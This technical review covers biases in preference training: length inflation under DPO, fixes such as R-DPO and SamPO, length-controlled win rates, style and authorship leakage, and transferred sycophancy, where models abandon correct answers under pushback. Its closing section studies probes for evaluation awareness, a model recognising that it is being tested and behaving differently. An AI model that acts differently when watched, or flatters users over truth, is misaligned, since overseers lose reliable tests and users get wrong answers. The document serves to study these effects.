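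DPO can also make answers longer, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Park and colleagues, who made the first close study of length in DPO, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the dialogue and summary datasets and sampled 256 answers per run. On average, the answers were about twice as long as those in the data, where preferred responses were only 5% longer than rejected ones for dialogue and 8% longer for summaries. Answers were longer with smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model drift further from the reference model.

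In one dialogue run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training made the answers longer without raising their win rate.

Park and colleagues link this growth to the implicit reward extrapolating to responses unlike those in the training data. They found little or no correlation between the reward and length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward on answers that the trained model wrote.

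Part of that correlation may come from arithmetic, however. When a model samples its own text, the average log-ratio of each token against the reference is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative. The sum over tokens therefore tends to grow with length, whatever the model has learned. Scoring long and short answers from another model would test extrapolation more cleanly. The growth in answer length was measured directly, so this problem doesn't affect it.

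### A length term in the loss

Park and colleagues' remedy, known as R-DPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

The first two terms in the inner bracket are the usual implicit reward margin. The new term is the difference in token counts, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the developer chooses. It comes from subtracting a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the model is meant to maximise.

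The new term penalizes length even though it has a plus sign. When the chosen response is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from that pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a margin of 0, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer gets a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

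Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and give each extra token a weight of $u$, and the language model represents quality well. The implicit reward then has a weight of $u - \alpha$ on length. An $\alpha$ below $u$ leaves some of the length bias in place, and an $\alpha$ above $u$ teaches the model to prefer shorter responses.

At the same $\beta$, the length term made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Park and colleagues also compared runs whose answers had the same average length, because a developer can shorten answers just by raising $\beta$. R-DPO with a small $\beta$ matched the length of standard DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and had a win rate nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. On dialogue, R-DPO also kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, with answers almost half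 as long.

That is good evidence that much of the added length was not needed for the judge's approval, but it comes from one model size and two datasets with short responses.

### Length-controlled win rates

If the judge favours length, a developer can't use raw win rates to tell whether training improved the answers or only lengthened them. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has this problem. A model answers 805 questions, and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

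Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. The predicted probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on question $x$ is:

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{len})}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first part is the general difference between the two models, and the last adjusts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of the question. The middle part depends on $\Delta\text{len}$, the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting the middle part to zero and averaging the predictions over all questions.

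With this correction, the concise and detailed prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 ($p = 0.07$). Open models trained with RLHF tended to fall furthest in the ranking. One version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

The correction estimates what the judge would prefer if lengths were equal, so it removes the advantage of a longer answer that contains more information as well as that of a padded one. The regression needs both short and long answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has both, so its estimates may be wrong for a model that writes only long answers.

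### Removing length from the token sum

R-DPO keeps the sum over tokens and adds a correction, while two other methods change the sum itself. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly draws as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains and adds up only their log-ratios. Length-normalised DPO keeps every token but divides each response's total by its length.

The table applies all three to the jacket replies, with log-probability gains of 0.03 per chosen token and 0.01 per rejected token. The margins have not yet been multiplied by $\beta$.

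| Loss | Long reply chosen | Short reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO (sum) | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| SamPO (equal samples, on average) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Length-normalised DPO (average) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

To test whether the sum matters in practice, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In one, the chosen response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each. Standard DPO averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after the first subset but 40.6 after the second, and its score for following instructions fell to 6. SamPO averaged 50.8 after the first and 49.7 after the second. Since both methods used the same data, the loss function must have caused most of standard DPO's drop on the second subset. But benchmark scores do not show how much of the usual growth in length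 comes from the sum.

On the full dataset, the Tulu model wrote 262 tokens on average before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 15.0% with DPO and 17.6% with SamPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SamPO reduced the average from 422 tokens to 375 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.2% to 32.0%. On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54.

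Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and scaling them back up by the mean length of the two responses. This shortened the Tulu model's answers to 283 tokens, but the model's length-controlled win rate was only 14.5%. They suggest that averaging hides useful variation between tokens. The random draw made little difference, since three seeds gave average lengths of 372 to 378 tokens. $\beta$ mattered more. As it rose from 0.01 to 0.5, Llama's answers grew from 317 to 424 tokens, the opposite of the trend Park and colleagues saw with standard DPO.

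Thirty human annotators marked answers from a 72-billion-parameter model as acceptable or incorrect. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. SamPO's largest gain over DPO was in logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. This suggests that SamPO's advantage doesn't come only from using GPT-4 as the judge, but the share of acceptable answers doesn't measure whether the model had stopped padding them.

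A major family of open models now uses length-normalised DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares it with standard DPO and with SimPO, which averages log-probabilities without a reference model. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reuses the Tulu 3 recipe, and Olmo 3 is also trained with the normalised loss.

The normalised loss needs a larger $\beta$. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses 5 for an OLMo 2 model, as Tulu 3 did, whereas 0.1 is common for standard DPO. With a $\beta$ of 5, each token has a weight of $5/300$, or about 0.017, in a 300-token response and 0.1 in a 50-token response. Each token therefore counts for more in a short response. The model can still learn to write longer responses from data in which the chosen response is usually the longer one.

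### Length bias in current training

Olmo 3's developers found that changing the loss was not enough to control length. They report that models often learn length as well as quality from preference data, and then give significantly longer answers. For their non-reasoning models, they therefore removed pairs from the chat and multi-turn data when the two responses differed by more than 100 tokens. The filter made the model's answers substantially shorter, and in informal tests the developers almost always preferred the model with shorter answers.

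Length penalties have had mixed results elsewhere. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested R-DPO and a simple length penalty in iterative DPO, where the model repeatedly trains on its own new responses. Both reduced length only modestly.

Ferrara and colleagues give the most direct recent comparison. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MultiPref judgments. Their own method, BA-DPO, adds a bonus inside the loss when one response is at least 1.5 times as long as the other. The bonus serves the same purpose as Park and colleagues' length term, but BA-DPO learns the size of the bonus from the data.

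They also report a "held-out gap," which is the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices when one response is much longer, minus its accuracy when the lengths are similar. A large positive gap suggests that the reward relies on length.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap, 0.5B model | Tokens, 8B model | Gap, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
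| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO (one shared bonus) | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

DPO made the small model's answers 33% longer and the large model's 22% longer. SamPO did not reduce this, and made the small model's answers longer still. SamPO equalises the token counts, which can't remove a preference for length that is already in the labels. It also weakens the push against long rejected responses, which may be why the answers grew. BA-DPO removed roughly half of the added length.

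R-DPO removed 77–89% of it. Ferrara and colleagues interpret its negative gap as a sign that the model now prefers shorter responses, but a reward that ignores length could also produce a negative gap. Suppose such a reward picks the response that annotators favour 73% of the time when lengths are similar. If annotators add a length bonus of 0.8, close to the value BA-DPO learned for the small model, and the better response is equally likely to be longer or shorter, the reward's accuracy falls to about 70% when lengths differ, giving a gap of −0.03. R-DPO's answers were also still slightly longer than the starting model's.

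A stronger penalty did cause clear harm. R-DPO at its published strength of $\alpha = 0.02$ cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half the starting length.

### Useful length and padding

Many longer answers are better because they include a needed step, a caveat or an example. A length penalty can remove these along with the padding. In Lu and colleagues' tests on dialogue, SimPO produced replies averaging 15 tokens. One reply was "Sure!", where the preferred response in the data offered to provide links. GPT-4 still favoured SimPO over the starting model in 79% of comparisons, so a model can have a good win rate even when its shorter answers lose content.

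In Olmo 3, controlling length at the DPO stage lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that some of the extra text was useful working. After further training with reinforcement learning, however, the length-controlled model performed better than the uncontrolled one. The developers conjecture that shorter answers made better use of the limited space available in that training, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model.

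Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels alone can't show whether length has real value or every annotator has the same bias towards it, because the labels fit both explanations equally well. Their method can measure how annotators' biases differ, but not the bias they all share. By default, the method keeps the starting model's tendencies, and a developer who wants something else has to set a target.

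Evidence from outside the labels can help. For mathematics and code, a developer can check whether answers become less accurate as they get shorter. For open-ended questions, a developer can compare models at equal lengths, as Singhal and colleagues did with length bands and Park and colleagues did by matching average lengths. An improvement that remains at equal length can't come from length alone. If it disappears, the extra length may still have been useful, so someone has to examine the additional text.

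Judge scores can also help identify padding if they don't simply follow length. For Ferrara and colleagues' small model, DPO and BA-DPO got the same average score from a separate reward model, although BA-DPO's answers were 43 tokens shorter. This is some evidence that the extra tokens were padding. For the larger model, scores rose with length across all the methods, so BA-DPO's lower score could mean that its answers were worse or only that they were shorter. A more direct test is to show readers who know the subject the same content at two lengths. If they find the short version just as useful, the extra text in the long one was padding. Counterfactual data augmentation uses the same idea for training.

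## Does preference training learn style and authorship once length is controlled?

Chosen and rejected responses of equal length can still differ in ways unrelated to quality. The chosen ones may contain more bullet points or bold text. If one language model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, any habit of either model can help predict which response was chosen.

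Some developers, including Olmo 3's, deliberately take the preferred response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. They use model size as a proxy for quality, so they don't need people or a judge model to compare responses. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well this works.

### The case for pairing a large model with a small one

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that preference training can improve a model even when neither response in a pair is better than what the model could already write, because the model learns from the delta, the difference in quality between the two.

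The main experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet had preference training. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses, and one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the Tulu model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on Tulu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and a GPT-4o judge, raised the average to 63.0. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also gained about as much from the Qwen pairs as from its own preference data, reaching 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with its own data.

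A preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the result, since the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. Model size was also a reasonable guide to quality, as GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

Other work supports the idea. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to maths problems. The same weak model wrote all the rejected solutions, while increasingly strong models wrote the chosen ones. As the gap in strength widened, maths scores barely changed, but science and coding scores rose. *Olmo 3* combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by GPT because the two kinds improved different benchmarks.

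In the hypothesis's most controlled test, the researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. A small Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per response before training. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs with three headings in both responses left the average at 6.1. The researchers wanted more headings here, but the danger is that DPO would have learned the same thing if the extra heading had been an accident of who wrote the chosen responses.

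They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Two teachers, one more accurate than the other, label random inputs, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. If the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and their mistakes are random, the update has a component of about 0.28 towards the correct weights and about 1.25 in unrelated directions. The student usually still improves at first, because in high dimensions those unrelated directions rarely match its own mistakes. But it also learns those directions, so the proof is less reassuring if the teachers' habits are systematic.

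### How much one feature gives away

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* measures how well a single feature, such as a bulleted list, predicts which response is the chosen one. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that contain a list and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. A guesser picks whichever response has a list, and flips a coin if both or neither do. If the two authors write independently, the guesser's accuracy is:

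$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has a list, and the second covers the coin flips. If lists are more common on the rejected side, the guesser can pick the response without one. The general formula is therefore:

$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses lists in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Only the chosen response has a list in 49% of pairs, and both or neither have one in 42%. Picking the response with a list, and guessing when the two match, gives an accuracy of 0.49 plus half of 0.42, or 0.70.

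The paper assumes independent authors, but the formula holds without that assumption. If a list counts as 1 and no list as 0, the guesser's expected score on any pair is ½ plus half the difference between the two sides, which gives 1, ½ or 0. So the formula also applies to pairs that a judge has ranked.

Checking the dataset as a whole can miss the problem. In this invented example, half the prompts are about maths and half about code:

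| Prompts | Chosen responses with bold text | Rejected responses with bold text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Code | 20% | 80% | 0.80 |
| All | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

A language model's output depends on the prompt, so the model can learn to favour bold text in maths and avoid it in code, even though bold text looks harmless across all prompts combined. A developer therefore has to compare the chosen and rejected responses separately for each kind of prompt.

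### Pairs with almost no length gap

To test whether this matters in practice, the same researchers took a preference dataset built for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Its responses came from many models, and a judge model had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with ones from a single pair of models. They did this for five pairs and trained on each resulting dataset with the length-normalised loss.

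In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, the larger model's response was usually longer, but the two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap. With the 32-billion and 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen response was longer in 44% of cases, and the median difference was 8 characters, with the rejected response longer. With the 7-billion and 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen response was longer in 48% of cases, and the median difference was 0 characters.

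The original data raised the 1-billion OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The single-pair datasets changed it by an average of −0.14 points, ranging from −0.88 to +0.67. Both OLMo 2 pairs lowered the score, while the two Qwen3 pairs, which had large length gaps, raised it slightly. Length alone therefore can't explain why the single-pair datasets did so much worse than the original data.

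The researchers suspected that style played a role, so they described answers to school maths problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, bullet points and a box around the final answer, excluding length. A logistic regression on these features separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.83 for an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length gap. For a second pair, included as an extreme case, the AUROC was 1.00, meaning the author could be identified perfectly from formatting alone.

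Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. During training, it was also about 27% higher for single pairs than for the other kind of data. Since benchmark scores hardly rose, the researchers conclude that the models were learning to recognise the author instead of becoming more capable.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The researchers never changed only the style of the responses, which they considered impractical because the relevant features vary by topic. They also don't report how well style predicts the labels in the judged data. Unlike the single pairs, the original data involve a judge, and they also have more authors. High reward accuracy could come from a larger real gap in quality, or from a judge whose labels are less consistent. The researchers also searched lower learning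 rates for the single pairs because higher ones badly damaged the models. This gave the single pairs a fairer chance, but it makes the runs harder to compare.

It is also unclear why these results conflict with the 6-point gain from Qwen 2.5 pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Both projects replaced the responses in an existing dataset. One possible reason is that the newer project discarded responses that reached the length limit. The earlier data may have contained many rejected responses that repeated themselves endlessly, and learning to avoid those could have been useful. Neither project tested this explanation.

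### Many authors, or only one?

If fixed authors are the problem, using more authors should help even without a judge. In a further experiment, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* divided nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, it drew two models from different tiers and labelled the response from the higher-tier model as chosen. The table gives the average change on seven benchmarks, in points.

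| Trained model | Original judged data | Average single pair | OLMo 2 32B over 1B | Nine authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +0.98 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.53 | +0.06 |
| Mean | +2.54 | +0.42 | +0.95 | +1.01 |

Training on data from nine authors gave better results than the average single pair for three of the four models, but much worse results than the judged data. It was hardly better than the best single pair, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, although picking that pair from five after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. The clearest gains from using nine authors were in instruction following, at up to 9 points. The tiers were partly based on the same instruction-following benchmark, so the choice of authors may have helped as much as their number.

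In this design, the author's tier also determines every label, because the three models in the top tier write only chosen responses and the three in the bottom tier write only rejected ones. Mixing authors makes any single writing habit less predictive, but a model that combines several habits may still identify the tier.

Using one author for both responses in a pair avoids this. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of responses for safety training on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested the trained models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Models gave harmful answers most often when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o or another stronger model and the rejected ones were their own. They did so less often when a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool of models, and least often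 when it picked both from the model's own responses.

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few training steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell chosen responses from rejected ones. When the same model writes both, $p_c$ and $p_r$ start out equal for every feature, and only the ranking can make them differ. Wang and colleagues used the standard DPO loss, so length may have contributed to the separation. The effect was also specific to safety, and all the methods performed about equally on general benchmarks, unlike in the comparison of single pairs with judged data.

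Lee and colleagues also tested pairs in which both responses came from the same model. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each of 3,500 maths problems, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four kinds of pairs drawn from these solutions. Training it to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones raised its maths score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, the best of the four results, but training it to prefer incorrect solutions over correct ones also raised the score. Lee and colleagues infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That doesn't fully explain why the reversed pairs helped, since correct solutions presumably contain better reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from DPO training in general and not from the contrast within the pairs. If so, a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a model learned the intended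 difference.

### Formatting that the judge rewards

Even when a single author writes both responses in a pair, the preferred responses can contain more formatting if the judge likes it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, gave judges pairs of responses that were identical except for one kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75% and the version with a list 75.75%. In data labelled by people, the preferred responses also contained more bold text and lists, but the tendency was weaker, and people showed no preference for emojis.

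Zhang and colleagues then measured how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed every pair containing the format (bold text or a list) from a public dataset. They added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it. An unbiased reward model would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

| Biased pairs added | Picks bold text | Picks lists |
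|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each figure comes from 200 test pairs and has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the smaller changes may be noise. Even so, 0.7% of the data was enough to create a strong bias.

Bold text appears in 0.7% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, so its accuracy under the formula is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 0.007$, or 0.5035, barely above chance. The formula treats every pair without bold text as a coin flip, which hides that the response with bold text was chosen every time there was one. A developer should therefore also count how often the response with a feature is chosen among only the pairs in which that feature differs.

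These biases carry over into DPO. Zhang and colleagues had a Llama 3 model write five responses to each prompt and used reward models to pick the best and worst. Although the same model wrote both responses, DPO increased its use of bold text and lists, even when the researchers had removed both formats from the reward model's training data. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO with 60,000, and further rounds on the model's new responses strengthened the bias.

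A confound that predicts the label does not always make answers worse. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted confounds in 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one dataset, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date and the incorrect ones did not. If the remaining pairs are balanced, the date has an accuracy of 0.55 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The researchers trained three Llama models with three methods:

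- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which simply imitates the chosen answers
- DPO
- KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labelled good or bad, which need not come in pairs

Across nine datasets and 162 trained models, raising the share of confounded data sometimes lowered accuracy, sometimes made no difference and sometimes improved it. DPO and KTO scored higher than SFT on maths at both levels. SFT scored higher on most questions about documents, at about 0.40–0.48 compared with 0.30–0.34, but its accuracy on them also fell more sharply as the share of confounded data rose.

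Shuieh and colleagues suggest that DPO and KTO may be more susceptible to surface cues when answers depend on a long text. But the methods already differed at the 10% level, and every run had a confound, so the tasks may simply suit different methods. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model had started adding dates, since it could do so and still answer correctly.

### Traits that no reader can see

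When one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO can pass on traits that don't show in any individual response, as well as visible ones like formatting.

Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. Someone sees two unlabelled responses to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$. The probability that $C$ wrote $a$ and $R$ wrote $b$ is proportional to $p_C(a)\,p_R(b)$, and the probability of the reverse is proportional to $p_C(b)\,p_R(a)$. So the probability that $a$ is the chosen response is:

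$$\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\ln\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

DPO models this probability as $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$. The implicit reward that best fits the labels is therefore $\ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, plus a constant for each prompt. This reward measures how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write a given response. Quality affects the reward only insofar as it distinguishes $C$'s responses from $R$'s.

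The result also helps explain how a model can overshoot both of its teachers, as with the 81 headings. Under the standard loss, a model that fully learned this reward would multiply the probability of each response by $(p_C/p_R)^{1/\beta}$ and then rescale, though training normally stops long before the model learns the reward fully. With $\beta = 0.1$, if $C$ is twice as likely as $R$ to write a response, that response's probability would be multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling.

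*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO. The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before DPO and 31.6% of the time after.

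Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 38.1%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. The prompts did not cause the increase. DPO on Tulu 3's original data lowered that model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but when the two Qwen3 models rewrote the responses to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27.0%.

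The Olmo 3 data did not look sycophantic. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 of those. A judge model rated chosen and rejected responses as agreeing with users about equally often. When only one response endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The researchers also scored each pair by how closely its difference in activations matched the change that DPO caused. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs had little effect on sycophancy, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

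The researchers then trained more student models on pairs in which the two responses came from different teachers, and compared each student's sycophancy rate with its teachers' rates. The log of the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Some of the results are below.

| Chosen author over rejected author | Teachers' rates | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
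| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 6.7% and 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9% and 24.2% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |

A student's sycophancy depends more on the difference between its two teachers than on how sycophantic either one is. Qwen3 4B is far less sycophantic than Llama 8B, but its student was more sycophantic than Llama 8B's because the teacher it was paired with was almost never sycophantic.

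However, the ratio may not fully explain the results. In every Qwen3 and Llama dataset, choosing the larger model's responses made the student more sycophantic than it was before DPO, and choosing the smaller model's made it less so. This held even for Qwen3 14B and 4B, where the larger model is slightly less sycophantic and the ratio predicts the opposite. The OLMo 2 pairs followed the ratio rather than size. The larger teachers are mostly also the more sycophantic ones, so size and sycophancy are confounded in this experiment.

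Six other preference methods raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen responses raised it to only 21.3%. Safety may transfer in a similar way. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training on the Qwen 2.5 pairs reduced the Tulu model's average resistance to jailbreaks from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suggest this happened because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But resistance also fell, to 82.0, with a Llama pair in which the model that wrote the chosen responses was harder to jailbreak, so the difference in resistance between the paired models can't be the only cause.

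It is also unclear what the sycophancy rate measures. Every first answer was correct, so any change of answer counted as sycophantic. Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer only 0.6% of the time after a general objection, but 59.1% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option. It may repeat its answer unless the user supplies an alternative. The students may therefore have learned to revise their answers when challenged, which would be useful whenever the first answer was wrong. Repeating the test on questions that the models initially got wrong would help distinguish this from sycophancy.

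## Do probes for evaluation awareness detect testing or the format of tests?

A linear probe outputs only a score, unlike a model trained on confounded preferences, whose writing shows what it has learned. A probe that has learned a confound can therefore look just like one that has learned the concept. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, have this problem.

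Developers want probes for evaluation awareness because a safety test is less informative if models behave better whenever they recognise that they are being tested. Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, so researchers look for signs of recognition in its activations instead.

### What the probes measure

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built difference-of-means probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one of their contrastive pairs, a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as lettered choices. One copy ends with the letter for "Yes" and the other with the letter for "No".

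They then scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment (ordinary use). Each prompt's score was the average projection of its tokens onto the probe direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation, not just spurious correlations.

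Other researchers used the same method to compare models and got conflicting results. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found higher scores in larger models (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025). Manek tested 11 models and found no such pattern (*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, 2026). In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

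Both studies tried every layer and reported the best. Chaudhary and colleagues plot the distance from chance, $|\text{AUROC}-0.5|$, so a probe that ranks every deployment prompt as more test-like than every test prompt gets the maximum score of 0.5. Manek warns against interpreting the sign of a score, because the direction comes from answer letters while the scores come from whole prompts. These numbers therefore measure how well a direction separates two sets of prompts, whatever the reason.

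### Crossing context with format

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. Some real user requests also got test-like scores because they contained maths questions that resembled a benchmark.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context (test or ordinary use) from format (benchmark or casual) with a dataset containing every combination of the two. The benchmark-format tests came from MMLU and ARC, which are multiple-choice, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The casual user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of them as benchmark questions. The casual tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.

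The benchmark tests had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the tests into 30 length bands and drew the same number of requests from each band, which left 1,076 tests and 1,076 requests of similar length.

She trained two logistic regression probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first used the usual contrast between benchmark tests and casual requests, and the second used all four cells. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

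| Prompts | Source | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast classified prompts by format in all four cells. It classified almost no requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in formal academic language but kept their free-form layout, so tone did not have the same effect. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers for some of the rewritten questions. Before Devbunova removed those answers, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, so the answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

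The 94.5% isn't necessarily an error rate, though, because a model can use format as evidence that it is being tested. A question with four lettered options looks like a test whoever sends it, and nothing in the rewritten text shows that a user wrote the original.

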